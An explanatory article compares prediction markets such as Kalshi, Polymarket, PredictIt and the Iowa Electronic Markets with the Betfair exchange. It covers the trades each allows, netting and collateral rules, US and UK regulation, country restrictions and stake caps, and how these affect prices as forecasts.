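# Prediction markets and betting exchanges: the trades each allows and what their prices are worth as forecasts

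## What prediction markets and betting exchanges are

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. A betting exchange is a gambling platform on which customers bet against each other at odds they set, and the operator takes a commission. Both bring together people who disagree about an event, hold the money of both sides until the event is over, and pay it to whoever was right. Outsiders mostly care about the resulting price, which journalists and researchers read as a probability, so that a $1 contract trading at 25 cents suggests a 25% chance. The quality of that estimate depends on who could trade at that price, on which side and at what cost, and the two kinds of market differ on these points.

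Suppose a candidate has roughly one chance in four of winning an election. On a prediction market, someone betting on the candidate pays 25 cents for a Yes contract, which pays $1 if the candidate wins. The person on the other side pays 75 cents for a No contract, which pays $1 if the candidate loses. On a betting exchange, the first person would *back* the candidate at decimal odds of 4. Decimal odds give the total return per unit staked, including the stake, so a winning $1 bet returns $4, of which $3 is profit. The opponent *lays* the candidate, which means taking the other side of the bet, and puts up the $3. Buying four Yes contracts at 25 cents is the same bet, because they cost $1 and pay $4 if the candidate wins, and the buyer of the four matching No contracts puts up $3. The contract price in dollars is one divided by the decimal odds (1/4 = 0.25).

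A bookmaker, unlike either, sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet itself.

### The order book

On both kinds of platform, traders rather than the operator set the prices. They post offers, each with a price and an amount, and the platform displays the unfilled ones in a list called the order book. The trader who posts an offer and waits is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. The taker is certain to get the bet, while the maker gets a better price but only if someone accepts the offer.

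*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces an order book from Kalshi, an American prediction market, as it stood on May 7, 2025. The contract paid $1 if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A taker could buy Yes at 32 cents, but only $33.60 worth. Anyone who wanted more had to pay 33 cents, at which another $3,336 worth was available. A No contract cost 72 cents, and that offer came from makers bidding 28 cents for Yes, since the two prices add up to $1. A taker could therefore buy Yes at once for 32 cents or sell it at once for 28, a bid–ask spread of 4 cents. A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could bid 30 and wait, and other customers would then see No on offer at 70.

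Betfair, the largest betting exchange, works the same way in different notation. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a football match between Germany and Italy in March 2025, when a customer could back Italy at 4.3 or lay Italy at 4.4. If Jim backs Italy with £1 at 4.3, Betfair matches him with Alice, who posted that offer, takes £1 from him and £3.30 from her, and pays the £4.30 to whichever of them wins. Someone who accepts the 4.4 is matched with the customer who posted that offer, not with Jim, so Betfair earns nothing from the spread.

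The same screen shows how little money it can take to move a quote. Customers had already traded £70,807 on the match, yet a £135 bet on Italy would have used up everything on offer at 4.3 and lowered the best back odds to 4.2. That would have raised the implied probability, the probability read off the odds, from 23.3% to 23.8%.

Since the losers' money pays the winners, the operator has to make its money from fees. Betfair takes a percentage of winnings, in recent years typically 2%. Kalshi charges a fee per contract, which only takers paid until April 2025, when makers had to start paying too. Whelan (2026) points out in *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* that an exchange has no reason to restrict customers who win too often, because their winnings come from other customers. A bookmaker does have a reason, since it pays the winnings itself.

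### From Iowa to the sports markets

The first of these markets was the Iowa Presidential Stock Market, which researchers at the University of Iowa ran on the university's computer network in 1988. Its prices forecast the candidates' vote shares in that year's presidential election better than the opinion polls did. It grew into the Iowa Electronic Markets, which charged no fees because the university covered their costs. US regulators let them run as a research project with a maximum stake of $500, but shut down several other markets that were not research projects.

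Betting exchanges began in Britain in 2000, when Betfair opened. Economists hardly noticed them at first. Whelan recalls that Steven Levitt asked in 2004 why gambling revolved around bookmakers when stock and futures traders posted offers to each other. By then, Betfair's customers were already posting offers to each other too.

Intrade, a Dublin firm that closed in 2013, brought political contracts to a wide public, including many Americans. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examines every transaction in its two-year market on the winner of the 2012 presidential election. Intrade's old data give prices in points worth 10 cents each, so a price of 25 means $2.50 for a contract that paid $10. PredictIt, an American market in political contracts, followed in 2014. A New Zealand university ran it for research, and, like Iowa, it allowed only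 small stakes.

In 2008, a group of 22 social scientists, including four Nobel laureates in economics, published an article in *Science* that asked the US government to ease its restrictions on prediction markets. In November 2020, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts, licensed Kalshi as a "designated contract market", the status that a futures exchange holds. Kalshi opened for trading in 2021. Polymarket, which started in 2020, runs on a blockchain, and its customers pay in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. After a settlement with the CFTC in January 2022, it kept Americans off its main platform, and it returned to the US market only in late 2025.

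Until early 2025, betting exchanges mostly covered sport and prediction markets mostly covered politics. Kalshi then began to list sports contracts alongside those on weather, culture, company announcements and elections. Its trading volume rose substantially that January.

### How far the two are the same thing

Page and Clemen (2013) write in a footnote to *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* that Betfair presents its prices as odds but works by similar mechanisms, and that their analysis of prediction markets also applies to betting exchanges. Whelan similarly tells students that prediction markets are "essentially the same but have different conventions".

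Whelan's research supports this. In Whelan's model of Betfair, people with strong opinions become takers, people with milder ones become makers, and their choices produce a bid–ask spread. Bürgi and colleagues adapted the model to Kalshi. They had to change the fees and add a tendency to overestimate small probabilities, but they kept the matching of makers with takers.

Whelan does distinguish Betfair from the Iowa market, because Betfair charges commission and its trades happen one by one as takers fill makers' offers. The second difference applies less to prediction markets themselves than to the older theory about them, which was modelled on Iowa and assumed a single price at which supply equals demand. Kalshi, like Betfair, has two prices with a gap between them. The equivalence between prediction markets and betting exchanges therefore looks sound for the venues that matter today, but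 only as a claim about how they match trades.

This description leaves out many differences between the venues. They differ in whom they admit, how much each person may stake, and which positions they permit. On some, betting against an outcome is harder than betting on it. Some charge a commission on winnings and others a fee per contract, and the two affect cheap and expensive bets differently. Sport still dominates the exchanges, while Kalshi and Polymarket list almost anything with a checkable outcome. The venues also fall into different legal classes, and this has become the most contested difference.

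### Derivative or bet

In the United States, the CFTC treats Kalshi's contracts as derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on an underlying asset or variable. According to a footnote in the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency has used the term "event contract" since at least 2008 for commodity derivatives, often with a yes-or-no payoff, that depend on the outcome of an event. Betting exchanges have no comparable federal status, and each state decides whether to license or forbid gambling.

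Many states think that a contract on a football game is gambling whatever its form. The CFTC was once wary too. It fought Kalshi in court over election contracts, then dropped its appeal in May 2025 after the change of administration, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. Since then the agency has been on Kalshi's side against the states, and the courts have split:

- In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, reported.
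- In August the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada and held that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling (CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026) has the ruling).
- In September New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to decide who regulates these contracts, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026).

In *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, the law professor Vladeck (2026) counted three appeals courts divided two to one and three petitions before the Supreme Court as of November 9. In late October the CFTC had sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later Utah charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

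On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The proposed version, published in the Federal Register in June, defined "gaming" and listed factors for deciding whether a contract is against the public interest. Kalshi's lawyer William Havemann argues that the final rule makes the Ninth Circuit's decision moot (Sieroty, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, 2026), but a court may well disagree. For now, the CFTC treats football contracts as derivatives, while Nevada treats the same contracts as bets.

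Enright (2026), director of strategy at Britain's Gambling Commission, wrote in *Prediction markets* that a prediction market is "akin to" a betting exchange and would probably need the same licence, that of a betting intermediary. The Commission grants this licence to firms that bring bettors together without ever carrying liability for their bets. A minister, Murray (2026), gave Parliament the same classification in March, in *Gambling*.

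Which law applies depends on the subject of the contract, though. According to the law firm Katten, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, leaves contracts on sport and politics to gambling law but claims jurisdiction over those on financial events and some climatic ones. It counts these as binary options, yes-or-no bets on a financial outcome, and since April 2019 it has barred firms from selling them to retail customers. The FCA has held talks about easing the ban, according to Unchained's *FCA held talks on easing the 2019 ban that blocks prediction markets*, but has not changed any rule so far.

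The trading company IG therefore needs two permissions for what an American would call one product. *IG Group Plans UK Prediction Markets for Professional Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that it planned to open financial prediction markets to professional clients only in the last quarter of 2026. *IG Applies For UK Gambling Licence To Widen Prediction Markets* (2026) reported that it has applied for a gambling licence to cover politics, entertainment and sport, and hopes to start in early 2027. In Gibraltar, home to much of the online betting industry, government regulations instead make running a prediction market a separate activity from betting.

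### Why the permitted trades matter for the price

All of these differences affect a forecast by changing the trader's *opportunity set*, which is all the positions a trader can take on a market, together with the limits and costs of each and the capital it requires. Two people looking at the same price may have different opportunity sets because, for example, one lives in a country where the market isn't available or has already reached the maximum stake.

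Suppose a contract on an outsider trades at 10 cents, and a well-informed trader puts the outsider's chance at 4%. If the trader can only buy Yes, they stay out of the market. Optimists then keep the price at 10 cents, and it doesn't reflect the trader's view. If the trader can buy No at 90 cents, the expected payout is 96 cents, a gain of 6 cents per contract. Enough such purchases push the price of Yes down towards 4 cents.

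A trader who is allowed to make the trade may still not find it worthwhile. If the contract settles in a year and a savings account pays 4%, the 90 cents would have earned 3.6 cents in the bank, which is more than half of the gain from the trade before any fee. If the interest rate were high enough or the wait long enough, the bank would pay as much as the trade, and the trader would again leave the price alone.

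Even an awkward selling process may help push prices too high. *The Extent of Price Misalignment* reports that on many exchanges selling earned a higher average return than buying, and that the exchanges had made selling more complicated than buying. If sellers do better on average, prices have been somewhat too high, as one would expect where too few people sell.

Nobody can detect an error like this from one contract, since an outsider priced at 10 cents sometimes wins. Detecting it requires checking the *calibration* of many contracts. A market is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their prices imply, so that events priced at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Page and Clemen use the same definition.

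The *favourite–longshot bias* is a calibration error in which unlikely outcomes are priced too high and likely ones too low. For example, outcomes priced at 5 cents might happen 3% of the time, and outcomes priced at 95 cents might happen 97% of the time.

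## Which positions a trader can take on each

The price of an overpriced outsider falls only when someone bets against it. All the main platforms allow traders to do this, but some ways of doing so require far more money up front than others.

### Betting for and against

Betting for an outcome works in much the same way everywhere, since a back bet at decimal odds D is equivalent to a Yes contract priced at 1/D. A lay bet, which is a bet against an outcome, is equivalent to a No contract. Suppose a trader lays £1 on Italy at 4.4, the lay odds in the match against Germany. The trader wins the backer's £1 if Italy fail to win and loses £3.40 if they win, because the £4.40 payout includes the backer's own £1. Scaled down from a total pot of £4.40 to one of £1, the trader is risking 77.3p to win 22.7p, which is equivalent to buying a No contract at 77.3 cents.

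The same steps work at any odds. A lay bet at decimal odds D risks D − 1 to win 1, so the pot is D and the equivalent No price before fees is (D − 1)/D, or 1 − 1/D.

The two bets look different on the screen. A No contract's price is the amount its buyer can lose. Betfair quotes lay odds from the backer's side, and the stake a layer enters is normally the amount the layer can win. At long odds, the possible loss is much larger than that stake. In Whelan's example of England's match against Serbia in November 2025, laying Serbia at 14 meant risking €13 to win €1. Sporting Life warns customers against typing 42 when they mean 4.20, which would raise the possible loss on a £1 lay from £3.20 to £41. Betfair lets customers enter the amount at risk instead, and Whelan calculates that risking £1 against Italy at 4.4 would win 29.4p.

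Lay betting has also had opponents. *Have Betting Exchanges Corrupted Horse Racing?* points out that fixing a horse to lose takes only the people around that horse, whereas fixing it to win takes the cooperation of everyone else in the race. Regulators in Australia, France, Japan and California have argued against legalising exchanges because of worries about the integrity of racing. But a ban on laying would remove the trades that lower the price of an overpriced horse.

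### Posting an offer or accepting one

In Whelan's model of Betfair, a customer has five choices, which are to back or lay as a taker, back or lay as a maker, or stay out. In the England match, a taker could back England at 1.29 immediately, while a maker who wanted 1.30 had to join a queue behind €20,472 of earlier offers, which Betfair fills in order of arrival. A layer could accept 1.30 immediately, or ask for 1.29 and wait behind €15,759.

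The platforms also restrict which prices a maker can post. Betfair accepts offers at 1.29 and 1.30 but not at 1.303, and the gaps between permitted odds widen as the odds get longer. Whelan says quotes on prediction markets range from 1 to 99 cents, although some Iowa quotes go down to a tenth of a cent. Where the minimum is 1 cent, a trader who gives an outsider a 0.4% chance cannot push the price down to 0.4 cents.

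### Where the other side comes from

Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket all list No contracts that anyone can buy. On Polymarket, a trader can also create one by *splitting* one dollar of the exchange's currency into one Yes and one No. If the trader then sells the Yes for 60 cents, the No has cost them 40 cents. *Merging* turns an equal number of Yes and No contracts back into dollars. According to Polymarket's *How Positions Work*, exactly $1 of collateral backs each pair. If traders were paying $1.02 for the two together, anyone could split a dollar, sell both contracts and keep the 2 cents, so the two prices should stay close to a dollar in total.

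On Polymarket's separate American exchange, traders instead sell short, which means selling a contract they do not own. Under the rules in Polymarket Exchange's *Collateral and margin*, a trader who sells Yes short at 40 cents receives the 40 cents and must set aside $1. The trader then has 60 cents less to spend, the same as after buying No at 60 cents.

On the Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM), all contracts start out in bundles. Each bundle, which the IEM's *Objects Traded in the IEM* calls a "unit portfolio", contains one of each contract in the market and costs $1, the amount the whole set is certain to pay. To bet against one outcome, a trader buys a bundle and sells the contract on that outcome. The remaining contracts pay $1 if any other outcome happens.

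Rothschild and Pennock (2014) object in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* that selling short this way takes too much money. A trader who sells a contract short at 99 cents can lose at most 1 cent, but needs $1 in the account to buy the bundle first. The trader gets 99 cents back once the sale goes through, but a maker who posts an offer at 99 cents has the whole dollar tied up until someone accepts it.

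The bundle can still be much the cheapest route. The Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information* gives the quotes for the 2026 market on control of Congress early on January 31, 2026:

| Outcome | Bid (cents) | Ask (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic House, Democratic Senate | 20.5 | 36.0 |
| Democratic House, Republican Senate | 51.0 | 73.5 |
| Republican House, Democratic Senate | 0.1 | 1.0 |
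| Republican House, Republican Senate | 0.8 | 27.3 |
| Other | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| Total | 78.0 | 146.8 |

A trader who wanted to bet against a Democratic House with a Republican Senate could have bought the other four contracts one by one for 73.3 cents. Buying the bundle for $1 and selling the unwanted contract at 51 cents would have cost 49 cents for the same four contracts. Gaps this wide are unusual in busy markets, but this was a thin market in the middle of the night, with only 1,297 bundles outstanding.

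Traders do not reliably find the cheaper route, though. Rothschild and Pennock cite earlier work at Iowa, Oliven and Rietz's *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made* (2004), in which people with several ways to make the same bet sometimes chose a more expensive one. Takers made such mistakes more often than the makers who set the prices. Prices can therefore be sensible even when many traders are careless, if enough careful ones post offers.

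### Getting out before settlement

A trader on Polymarket who buys Yes at 40 cents can sell it at 70 cents before the event and keep the 30 cents, whatever happens afterwards. Kalshi customers can also sell early or wait for settlement, according to Kalshi's *Selling your position*. Customers of the broker Interactive Brokers close a Yes position by buying No at the same strike, according to its *Executions and Netting*. This has the same result as selling, since a Yes and a No together are worth $1.

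On Betfair, a customer closes a bet by making the opposite bet. Suppose someone backs a horse with £10 at odds of 5, and the odds then shorten to 4. They lay the same horse for £12.50, the original stake multiplied by 5/4. If the horse wins, they make £40 on the first bet and lose £37.50 on the second. If it loses, they lose £10 on the first and make £12.50 on the second. Either way, they are £2.50 ahead before commission. On a prediction market, the same trader would make the same £2.50 profit by buying 50 Yes contracts at 20p and selling them at 25p. Sporting Life's *Back-to-Lay and Lay-to-Back Betting on the Betfair Exchange* describes this technique and the reverse, in which the customer lays first and backs later.

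Traders who can close a position early can act on an opinion about next week's price without having one about the final result. They can also get their money sooner, which matters most to people who bet against long shots, since they put up most of the money staked.

### Netting

Suppose three candidates in the same race trade at 40, 30 and 20 cents, and a trader thinks all three are overpriced. Buying No on each costs 60, 70 and 80 cents, or $2.10 in total. At most one candidate can win, so at least two of the contracts will pay $1 each, and the trader can lose no more than 10 cents. If somebody else wins, all three contracts pay, and the trader makes 90 cents.

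A platform that treats each contract separately holds the full $2.10 until the election, while one that nets the contracts against each other requires only 10 cents for the same risk.

More generally, No contracts on k rival outcomes cost k minus the sum of their Yes prices, and they pay at least k − 1. The largest loss is therefore $1 minus the sum of the Yes prices. In effect the trader has bought a Yes contract on "none of these", here at 10 cents. If the Yes prices add up to more than $1, the trader is certain to profit. Rothschild and Pennock found such a case in January 2012, in Intrade's market on second place in the New Hampshire primary. A trader could sell every candidate for a total of $1.082 and would have to pay out $1 at most. With five contracts and no netting, collecting those 8.2 cents would have meant locking up $3.92. Netting reduces the money locked up enough to make such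 corrections worthwhile, and Kalshi gives this as one of the reasons for its netting rule.

The platforms' rules differ in ways that affect who can use this:

- **Kalshi** always nets Yes against No within a single market. Netting across rival outcomes, which it calls collateral return, is optional and off by default for new users, according to Kalshi's *Collateral Return*. With the setting on, No contracts at 60 and 70 cents on two candidates for one post cost 30 cents instead of $1.30. Kalshi also nets thresholds. Yes on more than 1 million airport security check-ins, at 80 cents, and No on more than 3 million, at 70 cents, cannot both lose, so the pair costs 50 cents instead of $1.50.
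- **PredictIt** nets automatically. In PredictIt's example, a trader buys five No shares on Iowa having the highest voter turnout, at 80 cents each, and pays $4. The trader then buys four No shares on Wisconsin at 75 cents, and instead of charging $3, PredictIt pays 90 cents *into* the account. If Iowa comes first, the Wisconsin shares make $1, less a 10-cent fee, and this reduces the possible loss from $4 to $3.10. A fee of 10% on profits would raise the largest loss on the three candidates above from 10 cents to 17.
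- **Polymarket** nets by conversion in what it calls negative-risk markets, where only one outcome can win. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets*, the holder of one No can exchange it for one Yes on every other outcome. Someone who converts several No contracts also gets cash. In an example from ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the NegRiskAdapter Smart Contracts* (2024), an audit of the software, 100 No contracts on each of two outcomes out of three become 100 Yes contracts on the third outcome and $100. If the race above had a fourth candidate and nobody else, the three No contracts would become one Yes on that candidate plus $2. Polymarket's standard markets have no such link.
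- **Polymarket's American exchange** reduces the collateral on rival short positions if the customer's account has the setting on. In the example in Polymarket Exchange's *Mutually exclusive collateral return*, a trader who is short 9,000 contracts on one candidate and 1,000 on another sets aside $9,000 instead of $10,000. *Collateral and margin*, from the same documentation, rules out any release of collateral for offsetting positions. It may simply describe accounts with the setting off, but a customer would do well to check before relying on it.

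On the Iowa market, a trader can bet against all three overpriced contracts with a single bundle, so no special rule is needed. The trader buys the bundle for $1, sells the three contracts for 40, 30 and 20 cents, and keeps the rest at a net cost of 10 cents.

Betting exchanges net lay bets within one market, according to OddsMonkey's *What Is Combined Shared Liability*, a guide for exchange bettors. If a customer lays both England and Germany in the same match, only one of the bets can lose, so the exchange reduces the customer's total liability. It does not do this for a lay bet on England and another on the correct score, because they are in different markets, even though the results are closely connected.

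With netting, a trader may have to pay to leave a position. Kalshi's longer explanation, also titled *Collateral return*, continues the example of the two No contracts that cost 30 cents together. If the second one rises from 70 to 90 cents and the trader sells it, they make 20 cents on it, but their cash falls by 10 cents, because they receive 90 cents and Kalshi takes back the $1 it had returned against the pair. PredictIt and Polymarket's American exchange refuse such a sale if the account cannot cover it, so traders who have spent the freed money elsewhere may be unable to sell a position they no longer believe in.

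### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

Netting No contracts is safe as long as no two of the outcomes can both happen. Buying Yes on every outcome guarantees $1 only if it is also true that one of the listed outcomes must happen. Often none of them has to. Kalshi nets groups that leave out some possibilities, such as a list of three possible Secretaries of State. If the Senate confirms a fourth person, every No pays and every Yes is worthless.

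Rothschild and Pennock give an example from the night of the New Hampshire primary. For a few moments a trader could buy contracts on Ron Paul finishing first, second and third for a total of 59.8 cents. The trade carried some risk even though it looked like a sure profit, because Paul could in theory have finished fourth, and all three contracts would then have lost. He finished a clear second.

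An "Other" contract covers any outcome not listed separately. Intrade had one in its 2012 presidential market, and Iowa has one in its market on Congress. Rothschild and Pennock note that Betfair does not always include one, so all the contracts on a question can lose. In Betfair's developer documentation, a "complete" flag set to false means that Betfair may still add runners to the market.

Polymarket opens some markets with named candidates, a few unnamed placeholders and an "Other" option, so that it can add candidates later. When a new candidate appears, Polymarket assigns the name to a placeholder, and "Other" then covers fewer people. Polymarket advises customers not to trade "Other" directly. Its price history is also easy to misread, because a price of 10 cents in January and the same price in June can be for two different events.

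An incomplete list is a bigger problem for conversion than for ordinary netting, because a No on candidate A equals a Yes on everybody else only if somebody on the list wins. ChainSecurity considered the case where every question in such a market ended in No. A trader who had kept the No on A would collect $1, while one who had converted it would hold a set of losing Yes contracts. The administrators could override a result, but perhaps only after other holders had cashed in. Polymarket replied that the risk was acceptable for certain markets. It now promises in its documentation that exactly one outcome in a negative-risk market receives the full payout.

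### Combination bets and borrowed money

A combination bet pays only if several things all happen. Bookmakers have long sold these as parlays or accumulators. Polymarket's version, called Combos, has a Yes, which pays if every part comes true, and a No, which pays if any part fails. On its American exchange, a customer can combine two to ten parts from different games and sports, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Launches Parlay-Style Combos Ahead of Football Season*. Kalshi also offers combinations, which SportsGrid illustrates with a 37-cent contract on a player passing for more than 250 yards *and* a team winning.

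That 37 cents is the price for both things happening together. Multiplying the prices of the two parts would give the same number only if the events were independent, and a quarterback's passing yards and his team's result usually are not. In the system that Polymarket's *How Combos Work* describes, the customer asks for a quote, and professional market makers compete to give one. These quotes don't come from a public order book, so an outsider who disagrees with a price cannot simply bet against it there.

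Iowa builds the combinations into its contracts. Its market on Congress has no contract for a Democratic House alone, so a trader has to hold two, one that pairs it with a Democratic Senate and one that pairs it with a Republican Senate. At the January quotes, buying both would have cost 109.5 cents for a payment of at most $1. Buying the bundle and selling the other three contracts would have given the same position for 93.5 cents. Rothschild and Pennock point out that if a market had one contract for every possible number of electoral votes, a bet on the Democrat getting between 200 and 299 would take 100 trades.

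They propose that the exchange handle all the outcomes of an event together. A trader would name any set of outcomes, a maximum price p per contract and a quantity q. The exchange would then choose what fraction x of each order to fill, between 0 and 1, so that it could not lose money whatever happened. For every possible outcome, the following must hold:

x₁q₁(w₁ − p₁) + x₂q₂(w₂ − p₂) + … ≤ 0

Here w is 1 if the outcome belongs to the set the trader named, and 0 otherwise. Each term is what the exchange pays out on an order minus what it took in. The exchange could pick the fractions that produce the most trade while satisfying the condition. A computer can find them quickly when the outcomes are the 539 possible electoral-vote totals for one candidate, but not when they are the roughly 2 quadrillion combinations of state results.

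Betfair already does a small part of this. Originally it matched a back bet only with a lay bet on the same runner. According to Bet Angel's *Can you explain Betfair's new bet matching engine?*, it now also looks for unmatched bets on the other runners. Suppose one customer wants to back the home team with £50 at odds of 2, and two others want to back the draw and the away team with £25 each at odds of 4. Their stakes total £100, which is what the winner is due whatever the result, so the three bets can be matched with one another without a lay bet.

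None of these platforms lends customers money to bet on events. Rule 7.1 in the *Rulebook* of Kalshi Klear, Kalshi's clearing house, requires full collateral, and NinjaTrader's *Prediction Markets and Event Contracts Risk Disclosure Statement* rules out borrowing on margin. The margin trading described in Kalshi's *How Margin Works* is for perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that follow an asset's price. Betfair limits customers to the money in their accounts, PredictIt deducts the largest possible loss in advance, and both of Polymarket's exchanges hold enough to pay the winner. A trader with a strong opinion but little cash therefore has little influence on the price. Netting helps only by stopping the platform from holding money the trader could never lose.

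### Why the two sides get unequal attention

In theory, buying one outcome and selling all its rivals are the same bet, so traders should give equal attention to bids and asks. Rothschild and Pennock tested this on the market for the winning party in the 2012 presidential election. Every day at noon from January 1 to September 30, they added up the bids for all the parties and, separately, the asks. In a well-functioning market, the bids should total slightly less than $1 and the asks slightly more. The total of the asks was further from $1 on 153 days, and the total of the bids was further on 100.

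A similar pattern appeared on Betfair, Intrade, the Iowa Electronic Markets and even the Hollywood Stock Exchange, which uses play money. During a college basketball semifinal between Kansas and Ohio State, the sum of the asks was further from $1 than the sum of the bids in 92 of 159 snapshots. Indiana's 2012 Senate race produced an extreme case the day after the Republican candidate made controversial remarks in a debate, when the bids added up to $0.97 and the asks to $1.147.

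They conjecture that people understand buying better than short selling and prefer it, and that the awkward selling procedures make this worse. Would-be buyers compete and push the bids up towards a total of $1, while fewer people compete to sell, so the asks stay too high.

The pattern is better supported than its explanation. The count of 153 to 100 is less decisive than it looks, because each day's quotes resemble those of the day before. Collateral could also produce the pattern, since without netting, selling every outcome in a field of five takes about $4, while buying them all takes about $1. But collateral doesn't explain the basketball game, where selling both teams takes about as much money as buying both, and the asks were still further from $1 more often than not. One game is limited evidence, but it favours the idea that people simply like to buy.

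Iowa's method of short selling may add to the problem, since traders have to sell something they have just bought. *Peering into the Black Box* (Gruca and Rietz, 2023) found behaviour in Iowa's 2020 presidential market consistent with an endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something you own than you would pay to get it. This would keep asks high. A No contract should help, because it lets traders bet against an outcome by buying a contract.

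Because of this asymmetry, the midpoint between bid and ask tends to be too high as a forecast. In the Indiana race, the midpoints for all the candidates add up to almost 106%. Rothschild and Pennock themselves doubt that the midpoint is the best summary of a price. Where the asks are far above the bids, the bids deserve more weight.

As of early December 2026 (January 2026 for Iowa), the platforms allow the following positions:

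| Platform | Betting against an outcome | Netting across rival outcomes | Leaving early | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair | Lay bet | Yes, within one market | Make the opposite bet | Back or lay several runners in one market |
| Kalshi | Buy No | Optional, off by default for new users | Sell the contract | Combos, which pay if every part comes true |
| PredictIt | Buy No | Automatic | Sell, if the account covers any rise in risk | Hold shares in several contracts of one market |
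| Polymarket (international) | Buy No, or split $1 and sell Yes | By conversion, in negative-risk markets only | Sell, or merge Yes with No | Combos, with Yes and No sides |
| Polymarket (US) | Sell Yes short | With the account setting on | Buy back the contract | Combos of two to ten parts |
| Iowa Electronic Markets | Buy the $1 bundle and sell the unwanted contract | Through the bundle | Sell contracts, or return a full bundle for $1 | Joint outcomes where the market lists them, as for Congress |

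## Who may trade, how much they may stake and what their capital earns

A trader can take the positions above only if the platform accepts customers from their country, and only up to any stake limit it sets. Country restrictions and stake limits keep different groups of well-informed people out of the market.

### Access by country

An American who has studied a Senate race for months cannot legally bet on it at Betfair, as Aktuğ and Torul (2026) note in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*. In June 2026, Polymarket's *Geographic Restrictions* listed the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Australia among the countries blocked from its main platform. Customers in Poland, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan could close positions but not open new ones. In Japan only the website was blocked, so people could still trade by sending orders through software.

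By late November 2026, Polymarket had sorted the places it restricts into three groups. In places under US sanctions, customers can neither open nor close a position, so their money is stuck until the event is over. In the second group, they can close positions but not open new ones, and in the third, the same restriction applies only on the website.

Such rules used to be easier to get round. According to Gizmodo's *Polymarket Cracks Down on VPN Users as Legal Pressure Intensifies*, Polymarket now blocks many addresses used by VPN services, which disguise a user's location, and sometimes asks for proof of identity. Its older prices may therefore reflect the views of people its rules excluded.

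Americans can use Polymarket's separate US exchange, so two people who trade "on Polymarket" may be using different order books. The CFTC amended the US exchange's licence on November 24, 2025 to let intermediaries such as brokers clear customers' trades, according to the law firm Dechert's timeline, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

Kalshi accepted only US residents in May 2024. It opened sign-ups to other countries in October 2025 but excluded the UK, Australia and the EU countries with stricter gambling laws, according to CoinPerps' *Kalshi Restricted Countries (Prediction Market & Perps)*. DFlow's *Prediction Market Compliance*, written for developers building on Kalshi's markets, also lists Belgium, Bulgaria and Canada as excluded. As of July 2026, Kalshi referred foreigners to its Member Agreement for the list of excluded countries, which Kalshi can change unilaterally.

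Traders on different platforms can easily follow the same public news, but they can't easily move money between platforms. If Yes costs 55 cents on one platform and No costs 40 cents on another, a trader with an account and cash on both can buy the pair for 95 cents and be guaranteed a dollar, but few people have both. Aktuğ and Torul found an average gap of 6.2 percentage points between platforms on the same contract in 2024, and they cite barred customers and the difficulty of moving capital as reasons. The figure overstates the effect somewhat, since six of their nine venues were bookmakers and they did not remove the bookmakers' margins from the odds.

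A trader can also lose access while holding a position. *Flutter To Close Betfair Exchange, Sportsbook And Casino In Italy* (2026) reported that Betfair's owner, Flutter, said in October 2026 that it would close the exchange in Italy because Italian reforms had made it commercially unsustainable. In July of that year, a court ordered Kalshi to void and refund the trades of certain customers in Michigan. According to an order of the CFTC (2026), Kalshi then planned to sell the customers' positions in the open order book at the current price and make up any loss on what they had paid. Such a sale can push a price down even without new information about the event.

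### Checks on big customers in Britain

Britain's Gambling Commission will phase in financial risk assessments for high-spending online gamblers, according to Dawson (2026), in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*. Betting firms were already asking some customers about their finances. Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025 as premium charge* (2024) lists these checks as one suggested reason why the money traded on British horse races at Betfair was falling. Some of the bigger layers had left rather than disclose their finances. The average amount traded per race had fallen every year since 2016, so the checks are probably not the only cause.

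A limit on deposits hurts layers most because they put up most of the money in bets on long shots. The professional gambler Neil Channing told the newspaper that a layer needs a large balance to survive the swings. If layers leave, the exchange loses the people who bring down the price of an overpriced long shot.

### Caps on stakes

Iowa's $500 limit has kept professional money out of its markets from the start. During the 2024 election, PredictIt let each trader put up to $850 into a contract and allowed at most 5,000 traders per contract, so the total in any one contract could not exceed $4.25 million. Once a contract was full, a newcomer with fresh information had to wait for somebody to leave.

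On July 14, 2025, the CFTC (2025) tied the cap on stakes to the amount that an individual may give to a federal candidate, then $3,500. The Federal Election Commission adjusts that amount for inflation every two years. The CFTC kept a cap so that the market would stay small, but it abolished the limit of 5,000 traders, which it thought "can create distortions in the data", according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*.

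The cap is a condition of the exemption that lets PredictIt run as a research project (PredictIt, *Why is there a $3,500 limit to how much I can buy*). In September 2025 PredictIt's operator, Aristotle, also obtained licences for a full exchange and clearing house (Bloomberg Government, *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange*, 2025). A market under those licences would not need the exemption.

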